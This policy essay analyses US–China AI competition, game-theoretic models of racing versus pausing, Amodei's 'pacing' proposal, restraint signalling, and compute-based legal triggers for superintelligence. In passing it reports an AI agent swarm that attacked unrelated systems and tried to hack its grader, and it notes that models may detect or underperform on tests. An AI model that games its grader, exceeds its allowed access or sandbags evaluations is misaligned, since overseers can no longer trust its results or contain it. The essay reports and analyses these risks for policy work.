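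*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a think tank at Fudan University, cites a Reuters report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or as many as 750,000 in total. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own".

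The Fudan centre blames the American conditions as well. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, where the Chinese fear someone could tamper with them. Beijing also doesn't want important data centres to depend on chips that Washington can cut off.

These are good reasons for a government planning for 2040. A government that expected AI to be decisive by 2029 would probably have bought the chips anyway. The fear of tampering complicates this inference, since a government that thought AI would decide everything would be especially afraid of sabotaged hardware. Still, Beijing's hesitation over the H200s is among the best evidence that its leaders aren't in the hurry that American labs describe.

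### Control, accidents and the decisive breakthrough

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). 陈's *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), a People's Daily article, quotes him using the same phrase at a conference in Shanghai that July. In his next sentence there, he opposed countries stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting their own security above everyone else's, apparently referring to American export controls.

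"Human control" could mean that AI must never escape its makers' control. It could also mean that people must make the final decision about using nuclear weapons, as Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024, or that the Party must control what AI does to Chinese society. None of these meanings limits how capable a system may be.

The third meaning seems to be the most urgent for Chinese officials. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (The News International, 2026) reports a warning by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. According to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), China dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering" and worried more about people using AI to tear society apart. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says China's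 leaders want AI everywhere in the economy, provided they can monitor and steer it.

The tone changed two months later, when 青原 (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and could even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

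The article doesn't call for a slowdown, though. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), calls for red lines that nobody may cross but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The Guangming Daily essay, whose author works at an industry ministry research centre, is stricter about safety. It argues that people can get around guardrails added to a finished model, so a general system should be deployed only if control is part of its structure. It doesn't oppose AGI either, but favours "governable" generality over unbounded generality.

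Chinese strategists seem to write more about a long contest than about one decisive breakthrough. A July 2026 commentary in Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, argued that Washington no longer expects to defeat China in a single move and is trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. It described the contest as moving to "more specific and hard-fought fronts".

Military writers usually discuss "intelligentised warfare" (智能化战争), the gradual spread of AI through command, targeting and drones. Some have predicted a battlefield "singularity", the point at which fighting becomes too fast for human commanders to follow. This threshold is one of speed, and two armies could cross it with AI far below superintelligence. The *Qiushi* article similarly warns that automated command systems could leave less time for decisions and that a machine's mistake could escalate a conflict. Tsinghua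 CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, adds that governments may mistake an AI system's failure for a hostile act.

All this helps answer a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised at a Washington event in 2025: if Xi listened to what the American labs were saying, wouldn't he find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable" (quoted in Rinehart, 2025, *China's AI Strategy*)? The panel largely left the question unanswered. The simplest answer is that Xi doesn't believe the labs, or at least doesn't believe their predicted dates. He might also expect China to stay close by copying, or he might be alarmed and keeping it secret.

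A leadership that doesn't believe the labs' claims about superintelligence also sees little reason for a preventive attack. Warnings like the one in *Qiushi* could change that, even though the journal calls for cooperation.

### What would show a change of course

The Party could change direction quickly. Segal judges that it is firmly in command of China's technology companies, whereas nobody has settled whether American firms or the American state should govern AI. Several developments would suggest that Beijing had begun to race:

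- A central plan uses 超级人工智能, defines it and gives it a date or a budget.
- The leading companies stop publishing the weights of their best models.
- The government pools several companies' chips for one project instead of spreading them across provinces and industries.
- Beijing drops its objections to American conditions and buys every chip it can.
- Officials say that an American superintelligence would be unacceptable to China, and describe what they would do about it.

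Most of these have innocent explanations. A company might stop publishing weights because its investors want revenue, for example. Pooling chips would be the hardest to explain innocently, because it would slow down the AI Plus programme, to which officials have tied their public targets. China has around a tenth of the world's computing power, which isn't enough to both fill its factories with AI agents and run the world's largest AI research project. Pooling might also be visible from outside, since large data centres are hard to hide.

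### States that cannot build frontier models

Most governments have to consider how to live with superintelligence if someone else builds it. The *Qiushi* article cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in AI. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers. They hope to become strong in one part of the AI industry, such as energy, chips or talent, and to gain more from using AI than others gain from inventing it.

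Europe has the strongest single asset. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and American pressure has kept it from ever selling them to China. Europe's computing plans are much smaller than America's. Zhou Li's essay (周) describes a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", while Chan reports that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Europe could try to trade access to its machines for access to American models, but so far Washington has used ASML as leverage more effectively than Europe has.

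Britain has a respected AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, but its electricity is expensive. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in north-east England that would have housed between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips. According to Zhou, industrial electricity cost about four times as much in Britain as in America, and a grid connection could take three to eight years. Knowing what frontier models can do is useful to a government, but it doesn't help much if companies keep their best models in their home countries.

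The Gulf states have plenty of energy and money but few researchers. They can host American data centres, but hosting doesn't give them ownership of the models' weights, and Washington decides which chips they may import. India has engineers, a huge market and nuclear weapons, but little computing power of its own. Russia, under sanctions, has even less chance of building a frontier model. Its nuclear arsenal is its main protection, and it may be more tempted than China to sabotage rivals' projects.

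The lead formula gives a rough test of Segal's warning that middle powers might never catch up. By Kahl's figures, companies outside the United States and China control about 20% of the world's AI computing power. Suppose, unrealistically, that their governments pooled all of it and started with a model as good as the best American one. With λ (how much extra researchers add) at 0.5, the pooled effort would do research at about 53% of the American speed. If American capability then doubled every month, the United States would be about seven times as capable as the pooled effort after six months, and its lead would keep growing.

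Followers could still catch up, however, if progress levels off, and in the meantime they can use other countries' models. A country with enough chips to *run* a model can download a Chinese one for almost nothing and be about as far behind the frontier as China is, and nobody can take the file back. It would depend on Chinese companies for the next version, and perhaps inherit hidden flaws. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes research on the security vulnerabilities of these models and the risks of their spread. But a country that rents an American model can lose access overnight, and Segal points out that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

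These governments' actions suggest that few of them expect a decisive threshold soon. "AI sovereignty", their usual slogan, means controlling their own data centres and models. A national model several months behind the frontier is useful for running hospitals in the local language and discouraging foreign companies from overcharging, but it would be nearly useless against a state with a superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence within three years would do better to spend the money on securing a firm alliance with the likely winner, or on persuading everyone to stop.

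## Choosing between racing, restraint and a halt

A government that expects no decisive threshold can treat AI as an ordinary technology, adopting it quickly and regulating it where it does harm. On the public evidence, Washington and Beijing are both doing roughly this. A government that does expect a threshold has harder choices. It could race for dominance, keep its lead while slowing development enough to make its systems safe, show restraint by convincing rivals that it won't use a lead to destroy them, or seek a moratorium on superintelligence. Each strategy depends on what the government believes about superintelligence and about its rivals.

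| Strategy | What superintelligence would bring | Could its builders control it? | What rivals would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for dominance | Lasting power for the first builder | Yes, even in a hurry | Race regardless, and lose |
| Keep a lead but pace development | Great power for whoever leads | Yes, given some extra time | Stay behind while the leader slows down |
| Show restraint | Dominance, or at least the fear of it | Yes | Attack if frightened, but believe a good enough assurance |
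| Moratorium | Catastrophe | No, or not yet | Stop if everyone else does |
| Ordinary technology | No break with the past | Mostly beside the point | Compete for customers |

Some of these strategies can be combined. A leader that slows down also frightens its rivals less, so pacing helps with restraint. Some advocates of racing hope to finish with an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win. The United States would share the benefits and not interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence.

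### How far the quarrel is about facts

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences cheaply and at little risk. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or lose their power for good, either through a sudden takeover or by handing over one job after another. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will do some or nearly all of the work that people do now, but won't end civilisation or let one state defeat the rest. People who hold this last view range from those who are optimistic about growth to those who fear unemployment and mass manipulation.

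The camps differ on two factual questions: how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, and whether its builders can control it. Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree on the first question but disagree on the second. Believers in replacement reject the answer to the first that the other two camps share. Someone who wants to race may therefore have more in common with someone who wants a ban than either has with an official who thinks AI is like electricity.

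Evidence could in principle settle both questions, but the choice also depends on values. Suppose two officials agree that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of a superintelligence. One may still race because he thinks living under a rival's rule would be nearly as bad as extinction, while the other refuses. Many experts also hedge between the doctrines, so an expert's doctrine doesn't always reveal which strategy he or she prefers.

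### When self-interest favours a pause

The usual case against a moratorium is that each state does better by racing, whatever the others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a mathematical game in which two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that paused can still win, but more slowly and without that risk.

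Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage: at W = 1 the loser is left with nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. A catastrophe costs each side C. A state's expected result is then

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is the chance that its own system would stay under control (0.85 if it races, 1 if it pauses) and s′ is the same chance for its rival. The probability of winning depends on who is ahead and on the speed that a state gains by racing against a rival that pauses.

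Depending on these numbers, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the state that is behind races in the hope of overtaking it.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause, and no other outcome is stable.

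In this example, two states are equally capable and C = 1, meaning that catastrophe is as far below total defeat as total defeat is below victory. When the model is set to make the race fairly predictable, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. The table gives a state's expected result for two values of W.

| What happens | Winner takes all (W = 1) | Loser keeps something (W = 0.7) |
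|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 |

If the winner takes all, each state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would each get 0.50 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. At W = 0.7, a state whose rival pauses does slightly better by pausing too (0.65 against 0.63). Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, so the states have moved from Preemption to Trust. This switch happens when W falls below about 0.77.

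The game's result can be reversed by changing the assumption about how much the winner gains over the loser, but not the one about how dangerous AI is. James Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence is usually a reason for calm. In this game it is also a reason to think that a pause could hold, because losing the race would be bearable if deterrence survives.

Raising C, which measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, also favors pausing. If the winner takes all, Trust begins when C passes about 1.6, and at about 8.9 pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. A leader may not reach even these seemingly modest values when a catastrophe could include human extinction. One who considers foreign rule as bad as extinction sets C at zero and races.

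A lead can make a joint pause easier or harder to reach. Suppose that the winner takes all and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. At C = 2, equal states would be in the Trust world, but these two are in Subversion, because the leader can bear the risk of pausing and the follower sees its only chance to win. Once C passes about 3.6, however, a joint pause is the only stable outcome, whereas equal states would need a C of 8.9. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America keeps its advantage in computing power, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, nothing would stop both from pushing ahead. The game supports this view only if the state that is behind also greatly fears losing control.

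In this game, "pausing" means building superintelligence carefully rather than halting, although the paper's subtitle refers to a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and the game assigns no value to a world in which nobody has superintelligence. It therefore models an agreement to slow down and is less informative about an indefinite ban.

The model also uses the same figure, 15%, for both the danger of racing and the speed a racing state gains, so it can't describe a reckless shortcut that saves hardly any time. The figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain. They also acknowledge that the game leaves out the possibility that the loser later builds its own superintelligence.

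Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards a pause because leaders increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Most of this came before the present US administration, whose president has dismissed such warnings. In the game, only the beliefs of the people who decide can change the outcome. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.)

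### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants advocates of racing two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that a state which believes both has good reason not to race, because it would have to get past three dangers to win.

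1. *War.* If superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres first. The racing state could escape this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its rivals thought that they could win the race themselves.
2. *Loss of control.* A machine able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of its owner. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and fast growth is when control is hardest. Competition adds pressure to skip precautions.
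3. *Concentration of power.* Whoever controls such a machine could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones. A secret crash programme would leave voters and legislators little chance to prevent it, so a race to protect liberal democracy might end it.

These dangers add up even if each is moderate. A state with an 80% chance of surviving each one would have only about a 51% chance of surviving all three.

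Katzke and Futerman argue that this turns the supposed prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which states prefer joint restraint and race only if they expect others to. Roussel and colleagues have since limited that conclusion to cases where states fear a catastrophe enough or where losing the race isn't too bad.

The argument is strong against anyone who expects a sudden and total military advantage, but weaker against people who expect AI to shift power gradually. Those people, however, have little reason to race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman make this point when they distinguish such a race from keeping a general lead in technology.

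It also depends on rivals sharing the belief in a decisive advantage. Public statements by China's leaders suggest that they don't. If so, an attack is less likely, but China is also less likely to race, and fear of a Chinese race is the main reason for an American one.

The weakest claim is that an agreement would be easier to check because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would stand outside the ordinary economy. That was plausible for a project modelled on the Manhattan Project, but by late 2026 the most likely builders are companies that sell closely related models to programmers and offices.

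### The rival who keeps going

Most critics of restraint make the simpler argument that China wouldn't stop. Roussel and colleagues quote an American Enterprise Institute commentary that answered the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition by pointing to Alibaba's plan for superintelligence. The commentary concluded that a unilateral moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage". An UnHerd article about a milder American proposal was titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026).

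This is a sound objection to stopping alone. In the game above, a state that pauses while an equal rival races gets the worst result in both columns. But hardly anyone proposes that the United States stop permanently regardless of what China does, and the objection doesn't show that China would refuse to stop if the United States did too. The claim that a rival will race regardless can also be self-fulfilling, because in the Trust world each side races only when it expects the other to.

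Salib (2026) gives a better version of the objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China won't sign an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China, and to use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat might work, but it would also give Beijing a reason to finish building its own chip industry sooner.

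In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if each side had enough confidence that the other was also constrained. Shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

The most prominent proposal for a middle course between a race and a halt comes from a company that is in the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

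Amodei gives two reasons for making this call now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader scoring its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

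The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs the help of governments.
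3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. He writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He argues that they can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

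In a passage that Bauschard (2026) criticises in *The Race to What?*, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. He warns that if Chinese projects took the lead, they would neglect safety, and that if they avoided disaster anyway, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

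The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, so American companies could slow down by roughly that much before Chinese models drew level, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because Chinese developers learn from American models and papers and would probably slow down somewhat as well. Export controls could also extend the lead. Any further time would have to come from an agreement with China, the step for which Amodei's plan offers the least.

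Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. The passage Bauschard quotes doesn't answer these questions or explain how a better model would result in fleets of drones.

Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This seems unfair, since Amodei first mentions the danger of Chinese projects losing control of their AI and then discusses the drones. Bauschard is more convincing in warning that a large American lead could itself provoke China to attack.

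The proposal would also suit Anthropic, because a limit on everyone's pace tends to protect the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

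In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. According to Lotz (2026), Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in the essay. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

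The AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiating a long slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, America should resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race.

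Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down, and neither wants China to win. Their main disagreement is factual. Amodei thinks that careful builders can make the risk very small and that a year or two would help a great deal, while Lifland thinks making a superintelligence safe would take many years. If Lifland is right, no American lead is long enough, and a deal with China is no longer an optional last step. Neither has much evidence about how long this takes, since nobody has done it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

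### How a leader could prove that it means no harm

A state that intends to stay ahead, as Amodei wants, has to worry about what its rivals will do in the meantime. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, even if it could do so easily. They call such an attack "trampling". Such restraint would serve America's interest, because a nuclear power that feared trampling might start a preventive war. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States at times deliberately built its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the ability to win.

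A promise alone is weak evidence of a state's intentions, because an aggressive state would make the same promise. International relations scholars therefore look for costly signals, which an aggressive state would lose too much by faking. The most familiar kind is "tying hands", in which a state arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. For example, a president could pledge in public never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, and would then lose face by breaking the pledge.

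Patell and Guest explain why superintelligence makes it harder for states to make credible promises. One obstacle is the *power shift*. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and lose 10 in reputation by breaking its promise not to. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. The penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter it, and a state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

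The other obstacle is the *type shift*, a change in who leads a government or in what its leaders want. A rival may believe that the current president is peaceful and still worry about the next one, or about how absolute power would change the current one.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider limits on AI systems and the institutions that would use them. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specification that governs a model's behaviour, or use hardware to prevent AI from having certain capabilities. The government could set rules for who works with the most powerful systems, how agencies use them internally, and who can authorise war. The most ambitious idea is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action after which trampling would be very difficult or impossible.

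Such limits address the problem more directly than a pledge does, because they restrict what a later, less peaceful government could do. But a rival would have to check that America's AI really has the rule and that no second model exists without it, as with an instruction never to help overthrow a foreign government. Institutional rules are easier to see from outside, particularly if Congress passes them, but Congress can repeal them, and a president with a decisive weapon might ignore them.

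Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not be enough if a rival were certain that America would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Real rivals are less certain, so they are easier to reassure. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 90% chance that decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that America will get it, and a 70% chance that America would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these put the danger at about 50%. In the earlier example of a missile strike on data centres, attacking became worthwhile once leaders put the danger above one in three. If signals of restraint lowered the 70% to 40%, the danger would fall to 29% and the strike would no longer be worthwhile, even though America had not proved itself harmless.

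Private companies' statements also matter. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. When Amodei wrote in 2024 of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority", the readers he needed to reassure probably took it as a hint of government policy. A strategy of keeping a lead while showing restraint would require the labs to stop describing the lead as a weapon.

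### Choosing without knowing which world this is

Governments have to plan before all these factual questions are settled. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and the law student Tal Feldman propose a way to do so. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether catching up with a breakthrough is hard or easy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which combine to give eight possible worlds.

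| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a crash programme; tighten export controls as far as possible; explore mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, pace development and win others' trust |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Strengthen defences against AI-enabled threats while staying at the frontier |
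| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences, or hold back |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest for the long term in research and manufacturing |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly, perhaps by publishing models |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete on deployment, as with 5G mobile networks |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. They also recommend favoring policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed, and having intelligence agencies watch for signs that the world is changing.

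Current evidence suggests that catching up is "easy", since Chinese models are only months behind, and that China is putting adoption first. That points to World 4 or World 8. But the answers aren't independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if America reached superintelligence, and China's shortage of chips could make catching up hard once AI does the research. World 8 could therefore turn directly into World 1.

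Suppose an official sees a 40% chance of superintelligence, a 50% chance that catching up is hard and a 30% chance of a Chinese race. If these are independent, World 1, which requires all three, is only 6% likely. If the chance of a Chinese race rises to 80% once superintelligence is within reach, World 1 becomes 16% likely, which is far too high to put off planning until afterwards.

The scheme's one large gap is that it leaves out whether anyone could control a superintelligence, the question that divides the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding this question if superintelligence turns out to be within reach. It belongs in the scheme now, because AI is already speeding up AI research and lab employees doubt that they can release their best models safely. In World 1, a crash programme that would otherwise make sense would be a disaster if no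 one could control the resulting machine.

Some measures still make sense in most of the worlds. Sullivan and Feldman list computing power and the energy to run it, advanced manufacturing, scientific talent, risk management, alliances, and spreading trusted AI systems abroad. Unsurprisingly, since Sullivan is a former national security adviser, the list favours national strength, and more computing power helps a reckless race as much as a careful one. Risk management becomes a higher priority when the question of control is added. It includes independent evaluators inside the labs, protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has agreed to set up with China.

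Measures that suit only one or two worlds need more caution, especially if they are irreversible. Publishing a powerful model's weights might win customers in World 7, but in World 1 it would give everyone permanent access to the machine. A country can't recover chips it has sold to a rival either. A slowdown is easier to reverse, although the time lost to a rival can't be recovered. A crash programme is also easier to reverse until it succeeds. Placing evaluators inside the labs has a smaller downside. They would waste some of the companies' time in the worlds without superintelligence, but in the others they might be the first outsiders to see which world it is.

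## Writing the threshold into laws and agreements

A pause, a speed limit or a ban on superintelligence needs a rule for when a company must stop, and inspectors must be able to apply it before the system exists. If superintelligence brings the dominance some people expect, no court could undo a breach. Drafters usually handle this problem by regulating a proxy. Drink-driving laws, for example, are meant to prevent bad driving, but they limit blood alcohol because police can measure it before anyone crashes. A proxy works only while it is closely linked to the danger, and with AI that link can weaken within a few years.

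### Four kinds of trigger

The most obvious trigger is a description of what the system can do, such as "far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". It directly describes what the drafter is worried about, and new technology doesn't make it obsolete. But experts can disagree for years about whether a system fits the description, and before anyone has trained the system, they can only forecast whether it will.

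A test score is more precise but goes out of date quickly. If a 2026 law had covered any model that scored at least 50% on the coding test FrontierCode, it would have applied to Claude Opus 5.5 under version 1.1 of the test but not under version 2.0. Developers can also influence the result. A company that would have to stop work if its model reached the threshold has a strong incentive to keep the score low, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

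Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity that a developer must arrange months ahead, so compute is the only one of the four triggers that an inspector can reliably check in advance. Its weakness is that it measures an input to training rather than what the trained model can do.

The last kind of trigger is an observed effect, such as a cyberattack, a jump in unemployment or $100 billion in profit. Large effects are hard to dispute, but they appear only after the system is already operating. Such triggers are useful when small accidents give warning of bigger ones, but they are a poor way to stop a machine that might take over at the first attempt.

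| Trigger | Clarity | Ease of evasion | How quickly it dates | Can inspectors check it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability description | Low | Easy to dispute in court | Slowly | No |
| Test score | High, for one version of one test | Easy, by underperforming | Within a year or two | Only once a model exists |
| Training compute | High | Harder, but distillation and hidden chips help | Within a few years | Yes |
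| Observed effects | High for large effects | Easy to hide small ones | Slowly | No |

A law can use training compute to select which models officials look at first, and leave what happens to those models to judgement. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue that its model is harmless, and the European Commission may classify models below the threshold the same way or change the threshold.

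### One level of ability, two names

American bills have mostly defined the threshold by describing it. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The bill defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks.

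That is a low bar, because a system only has to match people, "most" allows for some weaknesses, and the definition doesn't specify which people. "Potential" lowers it further, because a system might qualify because of what it could do after more training or with better tools. The best public models of December 2026 probably meet this definition. That would have done little harm in a bill that only set up a committee, but a ban with the same wording would have outlawed products that many people use every day.

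Congress put the committee into the defence act for 2026 with much the same members and deadlines, but renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and dropped the definition. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, still mentions AGI several times, but the only kind of AI it defines is "artificial intelligence", using the definition in the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year.

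The older definition consists of five overlapping descriptions, as Dalton explains in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in an Aspen Digital collection of AI definitions. One covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could arguably include the software that recommends films. Dalton says this breadth keeps the definition usable as technology changes, but criticises its lack of meaningful thresholds.

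Other changes made the act vaguer than the bill. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, with ideas for paying for it through loans or purchase commitments. The act calls for a strategy for "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", which, like the Chinese term 通用人工智能, could also mean versatile products already on sale. The vaguer wording lets the committee start work without first arguing about whether AGI has arrived, but its members could sign the same report with different kinds of AI in mind.

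Two months after Rounds, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under its definition, an artificial superintelligence

1. operates autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings,
2. matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks,
3. might be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

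A system must have all three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them. The second is almost exactly what Rounds called AGI, so the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires no more intelligence for *superintelligence* than the Rounds bill did for AGI. It adds autonomy and self-modification instead. The bill does settle whether a superintelligence must be autonomous, which most definitions leave open. The third characteristic is very hard to apply, because AI already writes much of the code for its successors, and a determined lawyer could argue that some 2026 models qualify.

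The bill avoids most of the resulting problems by basing its main duties on the amount of computation used in training. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before deploying it. The department would use the definition of superintelligence to decide what to watch for. This arrangement is sensible because a company can check its own records to see whether the law applies to it, and examiners can use their judgement about the danger.

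The definition matters more in an outright ban, like the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. If Congress used the Hawley-Blumenthal wording for a ban, it might prohibit systems that companies already sell. If it used the higher standard from the Future of Life Institute's open letter, AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, prosecutors might have to prove that a system already met that standard. A ban on training above a certain size would avoid both problems, but it would also cover some harmless models.

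### A treaty that counts operations

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took this approach in a draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, but the draft doesn't require a test, because it treats any unauthorised training above its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

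The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces it. The main limits are as follows:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ on post-training.
- Developers must declare smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, and accept monitoring.
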